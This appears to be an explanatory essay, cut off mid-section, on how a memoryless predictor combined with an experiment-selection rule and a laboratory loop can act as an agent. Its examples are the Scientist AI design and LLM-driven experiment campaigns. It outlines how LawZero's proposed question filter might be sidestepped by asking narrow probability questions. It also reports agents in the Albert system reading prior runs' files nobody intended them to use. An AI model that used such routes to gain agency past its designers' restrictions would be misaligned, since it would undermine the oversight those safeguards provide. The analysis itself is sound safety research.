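# How repeated experiment selection can turn a memoryless predictor and a laboratory into an agent

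## The predictor, the laboratory and the loop between them

In closed-loop experimentation, the result of each experiment is used to choose the next one. People have always worked this way at the bench, trying a temperature, looking at the yield and then trying another. An AI model can now choose the experiments. Somebody gives the model a description of the experiments so far and asks which to run next. The laboratory runs that experiment, and the result is added to the description before the model is asked again. Each pass is called a round, and a series of rounds with one objective is called a campaign. If software controls the laboratory's automated equipment, a campaign can continue with nobody in the room.

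The model may be frozen, meaning that its weights (the numbers set by training that determine its output) do not change during use. It may also be memoryless, or stateless, meaning that it keeps nothing from one call to the next, so its output depends only on the present input. A language model that starts from a blank conversation at every call has both properties. If it also does nothing except take a question and return probabilities or a proposal, it is a predictor.

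An agent is, roughly, a system that favours some outcomes and uses what it knows to bring them about. Such a predictor seems a poor candidate on its own, because it retains nothing from one call to the next and so cannot pursue anything across calls. But the combination of predictor, choosing rule and laboratory can raise the yield of a reaction over fifty rounds, back out of dead ends, and reach a result that no single answer pointed to. The combined system steers towards higher yields, or at least behaves as if it does, and it is unclear where the steering comes from. This question matters a good deal for anyone who hopes to get safe AI by building predictors instead of agents.

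### The Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose such a plan, which they call the Scientist AI. They worry that the ways developers now train AI agents, by rewarding them for results or having them imitate people, can produce goals nobody asked for, including self-preservation. The Scientist AI is meant to have the understanding of such agents without their goals.

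The design has two parts. A world model takes observations and generates cause-and-effect theories that would explain them. It weights each theory in proportion to its fit to the data multiplied by a prior that favours shorter descriptions. Ten extra bits of description cut the prior by a factor of 1,024. An inference machine then takes a pair (X, Y), where X is a question with its context and Y is a candidate answer, and returns the probability of Y given X, averaged over all the theories according to their weights. If there are only two theories, equally weighted, and one puts the probability of an explosion at 0.9 and the other at 0.1, the inference machine should return 0.5. A system that used only one of the theories would return a confident number that might be badly wrong.

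Given the prior and the data, every consistent question has one correct probability. Bengio and colleagues intend this as much for safety as for accuracy, since a machine that can only return the correct number cannot choose an answer for its effect on the reader. A real neural network would only approximate that number, and much of their paper deals with the gap. The training data are a static set, with no feedback from the outside world.

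Using question-answering AI as a safety measure is an older idea, and such systems are known as oracles. In *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017) assumed that an oracle maximises reward and would escape its confinement to get more, so they looked for ways of assigning reward that removed this incentive. The Scientist AI, if it works, doesn't maximise any reward in the world, so it doesn't need this safeguard.

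Bengio and colleagues break agency into three components, each a matter of degree, to specify what they are leaving out. Affordances are the actions open to a system. *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues from LawZero, the organisation building the design, gives examples in rising order: a weighing scale can only display weights, a chess robot can move pieces, and a language model with internet access can send emails and execute code. Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer one outcome to another when nothing else distinguishes them. A chess engine has it because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier that only learns the frequencies in its data does not have it, but the same classifier with double weight on one class does. Intelligence is the acquisition and use of knowledge, including memory and reasoning.

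The design keeps the third component, which is the one worth having, and limits the other two. The inference machine's only "action" is to output a probability, and its training contains no signal about which outcomes anyone would like. Bengio and colleagues think that removing any one component would deal with most of the danger, but they constrain two because, they argue, agency comes in degrees and a safety case should have some redundancy.

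According to the argument, a goal is an arbitrary choice of what to value, and pursuing it requires a persistent state that keeps track of the choice. A memoryless system, which starts afresh at every query, has no such state. But the same authors observe that even a plain language model, with no goals of its own, can serve a goal if surrounding software writes the goal into the input at every step. So the state has to persist somewhere, but not necessarily inside the model.

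### The loop in five lines

Write h_t for the record at the start of round t, that is, the stored list of past experiments and their results. Write e_t for the experiment that comes out of round t, and y_t for its result. Let Q be the predictor and S the selection rule, the criterion that picks one experiment from the possible ones. A campaign is then:

1. Put the question, together with the record h_t, into Q.
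2. Apply S to what Q returns, which gives the experiment e_t.
3. Run e_t in the laboratory and measure y_t.
4. Set h_(t+1) = h_t plus (e_t, y_t).
5. Add one to t and go back to line 1, unless the campaign is over.

The weights of Q, the selection rule, the equipment and the wording of the question stay the same in every round, and only the record grows. The experiment and the result differ from round to round because the record changes and because measurements are noisy.

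In a made-up example, Q is asked which reaction temperature, in steps of five degrees, is most likely to beat the best yield so far. The record holds one entry, a yield of 31 per cent at 60 °C. Q ranks 70 °C highest, and the laboratory tries it and gets 38 per cent. With that result in the record, Q ranks 80 °C highest, which gives 44 per cent, and then 90 °C, which gives only 40. The record now contains a peak, and Q ranks 85 °C highest. Each of these four answers was a reply to a self-contained question about a list of numbers, but together they form a search that overshot and turned back.

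Line 4 turns repetition into search, though it only appends a pair of entries to a list, which any spreadsheet can do. Without it, Q receives the same record every round, and a memoryless predictor returns the same output for the same input, so the laboratory runs 70 °C every round. If Q's answers involve chance, it draws from the same distribution each time, which is no better as a search.

Lines 1 and 2 together define a function from records to experiments, e_t = π(h_t), and π never changes during the campaign. Bengio and colleagues define a policy as the strategy an agent uses to achieve its goals, and their example is the input-output behaviour of a neural network that outputs actions given goals and past observations. A frozen, memoryless predictor that takes the record as input and has a selection rule applied to its output has the same form. A printed card that lists what to try after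 each result also has this form, though few people would call the card an agent.

### The same cycle under two descriptions

Bengio and colleagues anticipated this loop in their 2025 paper on the Scientist AI. In Section 3.7.5, "No persistent internal or external recurrence", they write that an agent typically carries a state that stores its goals and situation and changes as observations arrive. The Scientist AI should have no such state. Each query gets a "fresh instance", two identical queries get identical results, and any mechanism that reads a long input step by step restarts with each query. To convert the system into an agent, they write, one could "feed the AI's own outputs and new observations back into the next query." That would let it update its knowledge across calls, which they aim to avoid, at least when they want a purely non-agentic system.

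In the notation above, that is line 4 followed by line 1. The warning appears twice more in the paper. In one passage, bad actors ask the system what to do to achieve some goal and keep feeding it the observations that follow each action. In the other, a user builds software that repeatedly asks what an agent would do, carries out the answers, and adds the new observations to the input. According to the paper, a user could do this inadvertently.

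Shortly after section 3.7.5, Bengio and colleagues recommend a research cycle to illustrate why science may not need agentic AI. The Scientist AI forms competing theories to explain observed data and proposes experiments that would tell the theories apart. Humans perform or simulate those experiments, the new observations are added to the data set, and the cycle starts again. Both descriptions fit the five lines, and it is not obvious how they differ.

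Humans run the experiments in the research cycle, whereas software carries out the actions in the second misuse case. This difference matters only if the humans can refuse to run an experiment, which depends on where review sits in the loop. A technician who runs whatever line 2 outputs is just carrying out line 3, and leaves π unchanged.

Another is whether the results go into the data set or into the next query. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), the later and more formal account of the design, depends on this distinction. It holds the training data fixed throughout a training run, and any later observations of the consequences of the Predictor's outputs may enter only a larger data set for a subsequent run. A loop that passes through retraining no longer has a frozen predictor, but it is slow, and people have a chance to examine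 each new version.

However, putting a result in the question and retraining on it differ less in information than in procedure. Let P_0 be the prior, D the training data and d a new result. An ideal predictor returns P_0(y | x, d, D) when the question includes d, and P_0(y | x, D, d) when d is in the training data and the question is x alone. These are the same number. This assumes that the decision to record d gives no further information, and a real network would only approximate both values. The loop can therefore in principle learn through the query whatever it can learn by retraining, and learn it sooner.

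The formal requirement of statelessness does not close that second route either. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues define statelessness as the absence of any internal record of earlier queries, meaning any writable memory that persists in the Predictor. A list that a laboratory's software keeps and pastes into each question is not internal. The 2026 definition understandably omits external recurrence, which the 2025 heading covered, because it applies only to the Predictor and the list is kept outside it. Even the safety filter in the 2026 design may receive a history of past queries as part of its context.

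The selection rules do differ. The misuse cases start from a goal in the world, whereas the research cycle selects for information. A separate generator proposes experiments, and the cycle favours those likely to reduce uncertainty about which theory is right. Section 3.7.5 describes the conversion into an agent without mentioning a goal, only the feeding back of outputs and observations, though perhaps a loop that selects only for knowledge is not much of an agent. The section also discusses the design of experiments as a related case, in which the AI might tamper with the sources of its information. The authors propose to exclude such tampering from the experiment's scope, so they did not think selection for information was harmless in itself.

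Bengio was more direct that April, when he took questions after his talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (Bengio, 2025). He answered an objection he sometimes hears, that a scientist also does experiments and that experimenting is agentic. He replied that experimental design can be split into three or four small, well-defined problems, such as estimating how much an experiment would reveal. Each piece is non-agentic, but if you connect them and add a guardrail that checks whether the experiment is useful and harmless, "you end up with something that is agentic", with what he thinks are pretty strong guarantees of safety. This is hard to reconcile with using the research cycle as an example of science without an agent, unless the humans who run the experiments make the difference. The five lines are also more naturally read as describing something agentic.

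In LawZero's overview, Fornasiere and colleagues write that the system neither performs experiments nor desires understanding beyond what it can deduce from past data. When two theories fit equally well, it averages across them. They add that it has no drive to resolve the uncertainty and "no channel through which a user could instill one". This seems right for the predictor alone. But the loop doesn't need the predictor to have this drive, because the rule for selecting experiments supplies a preference and the record of past experiments carries information from one round to the next.

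In the 2026 paper, a Scaffold is a procedure that calls the Predictor and other tools, and a System is the Scaffold and Predictor together. Bengio and colleagues grant that the System may be agentic even if the Predictor is not, and they say their proofs do not cover the safety of agentic scaffolds. They also warn that many releases, each acceptable on its own, could add up to a larger effect over a whole deployment. *AI Safety* (2026), an outside account of the design, also locates the agency in the scaffold, which receives a goal, develops a plan and proposes actions, such as deploying a software patch. The scaffold in the experiment loop can be harder to recognise, since it may consist only of a list and a rule, with no written plan.

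Fornasiere and colleagues are optimistic that two of the restrictions LawZero has in mind for public use may be enough: users may ask only factual questions, and they may not ask how an agent would behave. A second copy of the system would filter out questions that break these rules, along with harmful ones. This would catch a user who asks what an expert chemist would do next, but it would not obviously catch one who asks for the probability that the yield at 85 °C exceeds 44 per cent, given four earlier results, then asks the same about 75 °C and runs whichever experiment has the higher probability.

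## How returned results serve as memory for a frozen model

In the last example, the question about 85 °C comes with four earlier results, which contain all the information the loop has gathered so far.

### A fixed function that receives its own history

A chemist who remembers every experiment and result, and who always makes the same choice given the same history, follows a function σ from histories to experiments. A memoryless machine that computes σ can make the same choices if a clerk keeps the list of experiments and results and gives it to the machine before each round. In the first round the list is empty, so the chemist and the machine propose the same experiment. If they have the same history at the start of round t, they propose the same experiment, and if the laboratory gives both the same result, they have the same history at the start of round t + 1. By induction they run the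 same campaign to the end, so someone who saw only the experiments and results could not tell which of the two had a memory.

The argument holds for any σ. The chemist may be greedy or patient, and she may return in round 90 to a lead she dropped in round 12. A fixed function can compute any such strategy as long as it receives the history at every call. If the chemist sometimes chooses at random, the function returns probabilities, software draws an experiment from them, and the list shows which one it drew.

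Few real systems store their whole history. A more typical system keeps an internal state m, updates it after each result by a rule u, and uses a rule g to pick the next experiment from it. Because u and g are also fixed functions, the system behaves the same if m sits in a file outside the machine, with software passing it in at each call and saving the new version afterwards. Where m is stored still matters to anyone who wants to inspect or wipe it.

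All this shows only that a suitable function exists. Finding out whether a particular language model computes a good strategy from its record requires testing that model.

The history gets longer with every round, and much of it may be irrelevant. The theory of partially observable decision problems makes this precise. These are problems in which somebody has to act without seeing the true state of things, like a chemist who doesn't know where the best temperature lies. The belief state is the probability of each possible state s given the history, b_t(s) = P(s | h_t). If the true state stays fixed during the campaign, Bayes' rule updates the belief state after each result:

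b_(t+1)(s) = P(y_t | s, e_t) · b_t(s) / Σ_s′ P(y_t | s′, e_t) · b_t(s′)

If two histories lead to the same belief state with the same number of rounds left, the best next experiment is the same after both, so the record of which one occurred can be discarded. Statisticians call a summary with this property a sufficient statistic. A predictor that receives the raw record has to work out the belief state again in every call, while one that receives the belief state can act on it directly. Replacing the record with the belief state is safe only if the list of possible states includes the true one. If it doesn't, the raw results might have revealed the omission, but the belief state may no longer contain that evidence.

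### Finding a threshold among 1,024 positions

Suppose a compound starts to form crystals at one of 1,024 concentrations, numbered from lowest to highest. A test at concentration k produces crystals if this threshold is at k or below, and none otherwise. The threshold is equally likely to be at any of the concentrations, and the tests make no errors.

The following function proposes the tests. Find the lowest position in the record that gave crystals and call it *hi*, or set *hi* to 1,024 if there is none. Find the highest position that gave no crystals, add one, and call the result *lo*, or set *lo* to 1 if there is none. The threshold must lie between *lo* and *hi*, inclusive. If the two are equal, report the answer. Otherwise propose a test at the midpoint, (*lo* + *hi*)/2, rounded down. If the threshold is at position 700, the campaign goes like this:

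| Round | *lo* | *hi* | Test at | Crystals? | Positions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,024 | 512 | no | 512 |
| 2 | 513 | 1,024 | 768 | yes | 256 |
| 3 | 513 | 768 | 640 | no | 128 |
| 4 | 641 | 768 | 704 | yes | 64 |
| 5 | 641 | 704 | 672 | no | 32 |
| 6 | 673 | 704 | 688 | no | 16 |
| 7 | 689 | 704 | 696 | no | 8 |
| 8 | 697 | 704 | 700 | yes | 4 |
| 9 | 697 | 700 | 698 | no | 2 |
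| 10 | 699 | 700 | 699 | no | 1 |

After round 10, *lo* and *hi* are both 700. No strategy can guarantee an answer in fewer than ten tests, because there are 1,024 (2 to the power of 10) possibilities and a yes-or-no result can't be guaranteed to rule out more than half of those remaining. The function, which has no memory and would fit on an index card, therefore gives the best possible guarantee.

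If the results don't come back, *lo* stays at 1 and *hi* at 1,024, so the function proposes position 512 every time, just as the earlier loop would have stayed at 70 °C.

The belief state in this problem gives every position from *lo* to *hi* the same probability and the rest none, so the two numbers *lo* and *hi* could replace the whole list. If the software keeps only the latest result, however, the function never finds the threshold at 700. It tests 512 and then 768, as before, but the record then shows only that the threshold is at 768 or below. The next test is therefore at 384, which the first result had already ruled out. From round 11 onwards the function repeats tests at 694, 859, 430, 727 and 364 in a cycle, even though each proposal is sensible given the one result in the input.

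### How well language models use the record

The halving function was written for its task, but a language model has to rely on in-context learning, the ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its input while its weights stay the same.

*Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses this ability for search in a method called OPRO. The method follows the same five lines as the experiment loop, with a computed score in place of a laboratory. Each input describes the task and lists the best 20 solutions so far with their scores, from worst to best. The model proposes up to eight more, and software scores them and updates the list. In one task, the model had to find the slope and intercept of the line that generated 50 noisy data points. Its input included only the pairs already tried and how well each fitted, not the data points. GPT-4 took between four and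 six steps on average when the true values were within the range of the first guesses. When they were far outside it, with a slope of 36 and an intercept of −1, it took about 50 steps and tried about 116 different pairs.

A further experiment tested whether the returned scores made a difference. A model had to write an instruction that would raise another model's accuracy on school mathematics problems. When it wrote 50 instructions at once, none beat the starting instruction, which scored 64.4 per cent on the training problems. When it wrote eight at a time and received their scores, it reached 78.2 per cent by the fifth or sixth step, after fewer than 50 attempts. On new test problems, the starting instruction scored 60.8 per cent and the improved one scored 76.3 per cent.

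Searching well also requires trying options that look poor so far, which early models did badly. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a choice of five buttons. One paid out 60 per cent of the time and the others 40 per cent, and each input included the record of earlier presses and payouts. With the plainest prompt and 500 rounds per run, more than 60 per cent of GPT-4's 20 runs followed the same pattern, in which it pressed the best button only a few times and then never again. More rounds would not help in such a run, because without further presses of the best button, the record gains no new evidence that could change the model's choice.

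The only configuration that succeeded on this task was GPT-4 with a hint to explore, a request to reason step by step, and a summary of how often each button had been pressed and its average payout in place of the raw list. In 40 runs of 200 rounds, the share in which the model never pressed the best button in the second half was 3 per cent with the summary and 12 per cent with the raw list and an otherwise identical prompt. For independent buttons with fixed odds, the counts and averages are a sufficient statistic, so the summary loses no information about the odds and leaves the model less arithmetic to do. Krishnamurthy and colleagues warn that this may not carry over to harder problems. If there are hundreds of options and each has been tried only once or twice, an average per option summarises very little.

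By 2025 it was unclear whether models in scientific loops used the results returned to them at all. In *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025) replayed gene experiments in which a model picks 128 genes per round for five rounds, looking for "hits", or genes with a strong effect. As a control, they shuffled the results among the tested genes, so the record looked normal but no longer showed which gene had which effect. Averaged over five runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet found 59.4 hits with true results and 57.6 with shuffled ones on one data set, and 51.8 with true results and 57.6 with shuffled ones on another. Two smaller open models showed no consistent benefit from true results either. Gupta and colleagues concluded that the selections came mostly from what the models already knew about genes. *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (2026), which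 describes a self-driving laboratory, cites this study as showing that shuffled results do not change the selections. That slightly overstates the finding, because the study compared numbers of hits, and a model could change its selections without finding more.

Newer results suggest that current models do use the results returned to them, whereas Gupta and colleagues' findings imply that they hardly do. In *Biology-in-the-loop*, Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues (2026) collected 1,389 past CRISPR screens, which are experiments that alter many genes to see which ones affect some trait, and held back 20 for testing. Each model chose 100 genes per round for ten rounds. In the control, the input still listed the genes already tried but left out their results. With the results in its input, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found 4.71 times as many hits as random selection would, compared with 4.38 times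 as many without them. For GLM-5.1 the figures were 4.00 and 3.65. Every language model in this comparison did worse without results.

Frozen language models use the record, at least in this setting, but these two models kept more than 90% of their performance without it. I expect shuffling the record to hurt performance at least as much as removing it, so the choice of control probably doesn't explain the disagreement with the 2025 result.

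 The models are newer and the campaigns twice as long, and either could account for it.

A network trained for this task makes better use of the same list. Edwards and colleagues built AssayFormer, a network with about 4.4 million parameters, and trained it on 1,349 of the past screens to rank the remaining genes from a list of genes and results. Its weights stay fixed during a new screen. In one example, they ran its fourth round twice. Its batch of 100 genes contained 7 hits when the input had no results, and 11 when the input included results for the first 300 genes, 24 of which were hits.

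In their best system, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the genes for three rounds, and AssayFormer then took over with the accumulated record. This reached 5.67 times the random rate, against 4.83 for AssayFormer alone. AssayFormer had played no part in the first three rounds but could continue the search from the record, which clearly shows that the record holds the campaign's memory.

The language models also explored less widely. Within a single screen, Gemini's choices covered the equivalent of about 35 groups of biological pathways, compared with 47 for AssayFormer and 57 for random selection, and Gemini's rate of discovery levelled off in later rounds. Yang and colleagues saw a cruder form of this in 2023, when their model often generated the same instruction for tens of steps if they turned down the randomness of its output.

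Zeng and Luo (2026), in *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?*, tested whether it helps to consult a language model again after every round. Anthropic's Opus 5 advised on how to set up a second, smaller model that predicts how well variants of a protein work, and on how to choose which variants to measure. They replayed 36 data sets, starting with 96 measurements and adding 96 in each of six rounds. On a score from 0 to 1 for recovering the best variants, advice in every round gave 0.391 and advice in the first round alone gave 0.390. The 95 per cent interval for the difference ran from −0.012 to +0.013, which Zeng and Luo note does not show that the two approaches are equivalent. With both approaches, software refitted the smaller model to the new measurements every round, so the results fed back into the loop whether or not Opus 5 saw them.

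*Understanding Large Language Models as Numerical Optimizers* (2026) attributes the limits of such systems to failure to grasp a problem's structure and to errors in execution. A better record can presumably help more with execution errors, as the button summary did by doing the arithmetic for the model. Neither limit is a lack of memory, and a laboratory can avoid both by giving the record to a different function.

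### What each kind of record carries forward

The simplest record is a raw log of every experiment and its result, including failures and oddities that nobody yet knows how to interpret. The log eventually outgrows the model's input, which Yang and colleagues named as a limit on the size of problem their method could handle. They kept only the 20 best solutions, so most failures drop out of the input and the model has no record of having tried those ideas. Listing the solutions from worst to best gave better results than the reverse, possibly because models give more weight to the end of their input. An ideal predictor would give the same answer for either order.

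Software can also compute a summary. The button counts lost nothing important, but other summaries drop information on purpose. *CADS* (2026), a method for measuring what a language model contributes to a biological screen, gives the model one list naming the candidates with high readings and another naming those with low readings, but never the readings themselves. The lists therefore don't distinguish a candidate just above the cutoff from the strongest one in the screen.

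A database avoids the length limit by keeping most of the record out of the input. Gupta and colleagues developed a method that uses one to store each candidate's name and score, and whether the loop has already tried it. The language model names a few promising candidates, and the database returns the nearest untried ones. This prevents repeats even if the model's input doesn't show what was tried forty rounds ago. The model can use only the stored results that the software retrieves.

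When the model keeps a notebook, it writes part of its own record, as GPT-5 did in the laboratory notebooks discussed two sections from now. Line 4 of the loop then becomes h_(t+1) = h_t plus (e_t, y_t, n_t), where n_t is a note the model wrote in round t. The note can contain an interpretation of the result and a plan.

A bare log contains no intentions. The campaign's aim is in the question and the selection rule, which somebody wrote before the first round. With a notebook, the model can also record plans. In round 6, it can write that an odd result deserves a follow-up once the cheaper options run out. In round 20, a fresh instance receives that note as part of its input and may well act on it, though it has no memory of forming the plan. Bengio and colleagues argued that pursuing a goal requires a persistent state that keeps track of it. A notebook is such a state, and the model can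 change its contents.

A language model's notes can preserve things that the log doesn't, such as which of two equally good plans the model chose or the conclusion of a long chain of reasoning. This is because real models are usually partly random, have limited computation per call, and often no longer receive the full log. In principle, a fully deterministic model's notes add nothing to the log, since the same model could work them out again with unlimited computing time.

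### Albert's log and knowledge base

*Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) describes Albert, a system that combines several of these forms. Rowstron and Chadha built it at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British funding body, to see whether off-the-shelf language models could discover unfamiliar laws by experiment. Albert divides the work into roles. An Explorer makes the first observations. Then a Theorist proposes hypotheses and experiments to test them, a Director picks an experiment or decides to stop, and a Technician runs the chosen experiment. Albert's raw log holds recent observations, instrument calls and the agents' reasoning, so each new Theorist receives some of the thinking behind earlier experiments as well as their results.

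When the log gets close to the model's input limit, a fifth role, the Chronicler, compresses the older part into a knowledge base, so a run can continue for many cycles without sending its entire history to the model each time. But the Chronicler has to choose what to keep before anyone knows what will matter. The summary may omit a faint anomaly that would have exposed a wrong theory, and later rounds can't recover it from the knowledge base. Rowstron and Chadha list loss of information during summarising among the main ways a run can fail, along with bad hypotheses, poor choice of experiments and weak execution.

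Albert was tested in five simulated worlds, each with about five invented laws, so that remembering real science would be of little use. The score for each world was the number of laws found in the best of three runs, with no penalty for wrong laws. GPT-5.5 found all five laws of the chemistry world, and Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. In the ecology, physics and genetics worlds, neither found more than three. This is decent evidence that a frozen model with a log and a summary can work out unfamiliar rules over many rounds, at least with simulated instruments. The test compared models but didn't include a version of Albert without the knowledge base, so it doesn't show how much the knowledge base contributed.

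In a second test, Albert had to design a material from 40 compounds at low experimental cost, and some versions could pass advice from one run to the next. A filter removed exact values from the advice, leaving only lessons about strategy, such as checking a promising result again before trusting it. Across 50 runs per version, Rowstron and Chadha found that adding memory or the ability to write code brought surprisingly little automatic benefit, though behaviour changed in some cases. GPT-5.4 used about 35 experiments per run when it could write code, and about 22.5 when it also had the advice. Rowstron and Chadha also warn that old advice can go stale or narrow the search too early.

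In early runs, agents could still open logs and working directories from previous attempts, which gave them a memory that nobody had intended. They sometimes tried to read these files instead of working out the rules from new experiments. Rowstron and Chadha don't regard this as cheating, since old logs are useful evidence, but it meant that the runs were no longer independent, so they isolated later runs. For a system with access to files, the record therefore includes everything it can open, as well as the list that software pastes into the question. Emptying the record, one of the restrictions discussed later, would mean clearing those files too.

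## How the next experiment is chosen

Two laboratories can put the same record into the same predictor and get identical forecasts, but choose different experiments because their selection rules differ. For example, one might pursue the highest yield and the other the lowest. In many systems, the selection rule is a few lines of software outside the predictor.

Most selection rules have the same basic form. The predictor returns P(y | h_t, e), the probability of each result y if the laboratory runs experiment e next, given the record. A score u, which somebody chose before the campaign, says how much each result is worth. The rule picks the experiment with the highest average score:

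e_t = the e that maximises Σ_y P(y | h_t, e) · u(h_t, e, y)

Putting a minus sign in front of u reverses what the campaign seeks but leaves the predictor unchanged, so an audit of the predictor would not reveal the reversal. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (Li, 2026) also separates prediction from the choice of action. A model derives what would follow from each hypothesis, and a "scientific policy" picks the next action. Li's score for an action combines gains in prediction, causal understanding, explanation and novelty with cost and risk, so somebody has to decide how much each counts.

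The scores come mostly from three related fields. In active learning, a program chooses which examples a person should label, so that it can learn from only a few. Bayesian experimental design uses an explicit probability model to score experiments, usually by how much they would reveal. Bayesian optimisation searches for the settings that give the best value of something expensive to measure, such as a reaction's yield. Bengio and colleagues draw on the last two fields for the Scientist AI's experiments, citing Rainforth and colleagues (2024) and Garnett (2023).

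### Two theories and two tests

In 1956 the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed scoring an experiment by how much it should reduce the experimenter's uncertainty. Let θ stand for the unknown theory. The uncertainty about it is the entropy H(θ) = −Σ_θ P(θ) log₂ P(θ), which is 1 bit for two equally likely theories and 0 when one of them is certain. The expected information gain is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the result:

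EIG(e) = H(θ | h_t) − Σ_y P(y | h_t, e) · H(θ | h_t, e, y)

The same number comes out if you start from the result instead of the theory:

EIG(e) = H(y | h_t, e) − Σ_θ P(θ | h_t) · H(y | θ, e)

The first term is the total uncertainty about the result, and the second is noise, the uncertainty that would remain even if you knew the right theory. This version is convenient for a loop because it needs only forecasts of results and the current weight of each theory, both of which a predictor can supply.

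Suppose theories A and B are equally likely, and the laboratory can run either of two tests:

| | Success if A is true | Success if B is true | Expected success | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.53 bits |
| Test 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 bits |

Test 1 is as likely to succeed as to fail, so the uncertainty about its result is 1 bit. Under either theory the result is 90 per cent predictable, so 0.47 bits of that uncertainty are noise. The other 0.53 bits are the information the test is expected to give about which theory is right. Test 2 succeeds equally often under both theories, so its result can't favour either.

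Given the same numbers from the predictor, a rule that maximises information gain picks test 1, while a rule that maximises expected success picks test 2.

The campaigns then diverge further. The yield rule chooses test 2 in every round. The predictor receives the growing record of results, but the odds on the two theories stay even, so the choice never changes. If A is true, test 1 would have succeeded more often than test 2, but this campaign will never show it. GPT-4 had a similar problem with the five buttons.

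The information rule selects test 1, and a success raises the probability of A to 0.9. Running test 1 again is then expected to gain only 0.21 bits, because the likely result would mostly confirm what the record already shows. The expected information gain over the whole campaign can't exceed the initial uncertainty of 1 bit, but the number of successes can keep growing.

The halving function that found the crystal threshold was also following an information rule. Each of its ten tests gained exactly 1 bit.

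### Scoring for improvement

Rules that aim at outcomes differ among themselves too. In the temperature example from the first section, the rule picked the setting most likely to beat the best yield so far. A common alternative in Bayesian optimisation is expected improvement, which also counts the size of the gain. If y* is the best result in the record, then:

EI(e) = Σ_y P(y | h_t, e) · max(0, y − y*)

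Results below y* count as zero because the laboratory can always go back to its best recipe. If the forecast is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the sum becomes (μ − y*)Φ(z) + σφ(z), where z = (μ − y*)/σ. Φ and φ are the cumulative probability and the density of the standard normal distribution.

Suppose the best yield so far is 44 per cent, and the predictor gives these made-up forecasts for two options:

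| | Mean forecast | Standard deviation | Chance of beating 44 | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 °C, usual solvent | 45 | 2 | 69% | 1.40 points |
| 80 °C, new solvent | 42 | 6 | 37% | 1.53 points |

The earlier rule would run the reaction at 85 °C. Expected improvement instead selects the new solvent, which will probably do worse but might do much better. This leads to exploration, even though the formula doesn't reward learning, because only the upper part of the forecast counts and an uncertain forecast has more of its probability there.

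### One round ahead or the whole campaign

All these rules look one round ahead. A planner also counts what a result would make possible later. If b is the belief state and n the number of rounds left, the value of the best plan is:

V_n(b) = max over e of Σ_y P(y | b, e) · [u(e, y) + V_(n−1)(b′)]

where b′ is the belief state after result y, and V_0 is zero. To use this, software has to ask the predictor about records that don't exist yet, such as one in which test 1 has failed twice. A memoryless predictor answers such questions in the same way as questions about real records. Long-range planning can therefore be added to a loop by changing the selection rule alone.

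In the two-test example, planning changes which test the yield objective selects. With nine rounds or fewer, the best plan is to run test 2 every time. With ten, the best plan is to start with test 1 and switch permanently to test 2 once test 1 has failed at least as often as it has succeeded. This plan averages 8.02 successes, compared with 8.00 for running test 2 every time. Over 100 rounds, it averages 83.6, compared with 80. The objective still counts only successes, but when enough rounds remain, finding out which theory is true gains more successes than it loses.

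Exact planning is rarely practical. With ten possible tests, two possible results each and ten rounds, there are about 10 trillion possible records. *Adaptive Submodularity* (Golovin and Krause, 2010) gives a condition under which a one-step rule does nearly as well as exact planning.

The condition, called adaptive submodularity, is a form of diminishing returns in which an experiment's expected benefit never increases as the record grows. Formally, if Δ(e | h) is the expected benefit of adding experiment e to record h, then Δ(e | h) ≥ Δ(e | h′) whenever h′ contains everything in h. If this holds and no experiment has a negative expected benefit, the one-step rule achieves on average at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of what the best plan of the same length would (here e is the constant 2.718). If the one-step rule gets twice as many rounds as the plan, the guarantee rises to 86 per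 cent.

A weaker guarantee holds even with a mediocre predictor. If forecast errors mean that each choice has only half the expected benefit of the best available one, the one-step rule still achieves at least 39 per cent.

One of Golovin and Krause's applications aims to influence people, not to learn about the world for its own sake. A company gives a product to one person, sees whom that person influences to buy it, and then picks the next recipient. The score is the number of people influenced, which has diminishing returns in a large class of such problems. When it does, a loop that considers only the next gift is guaranteed at least 63 per cent of the influence of the best long-range campaign. In problems like this, restricting a loop to one-step choices does little to stop it from steering outcomes.

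The condition fails when experiments are useful only in combination. Suppose a cell culture starts in one of two states, high or low, with equal probability, and a drug either flips the state or leaves it alone. Neither a reading before treatment nor a reading after it shows what the drug does, but the two together do. A one-step rule that scores only information about the drug gives each reading a zero, so it would choose some other test that provides a hundredth of a bit. A rule that looks two rounds ahead would choose both readings. A one-step rule would also choose both if it counted information about the starting state, because the first reading would then provide 1 bit.

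Noise can also break the condition by making a test more valuable as the record grows. In the two-test example, a success with test 1 cuts the value of repeating it from 0.53 to 0.21 bits, but a failure in the next round restores even odds and brings the value back to 0.53. This does no harm here, but Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010) showed in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* that the generalised form of the halving rule can do very badly when results are noisy. They proposed another one-step rule, EC², and proved that it stays competitive with the best plan.

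In *Sequential Information Maximization*, Chen, Hassani and colleagues (2015) related the performance of the one-step information-gain rule to how separable different outcomes remain under noise. If the outcomes are not separable enough, the rule fails to select informative tests. This matters in practice because, as they note, the rule is the standard way to choose the next observation in many applications, from experimental design to automated diagnosis.

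Golovin and Krause's framework also doesn't directly cover problems in which choosing an experiment changes the thing under study. Laboratories have many such problems, since experiments use up samples, wear out instruments and leave residues. In those cases there is no general guarantee that a one-step rule and a planner will get similar results.

### Sampling instead of taking the best

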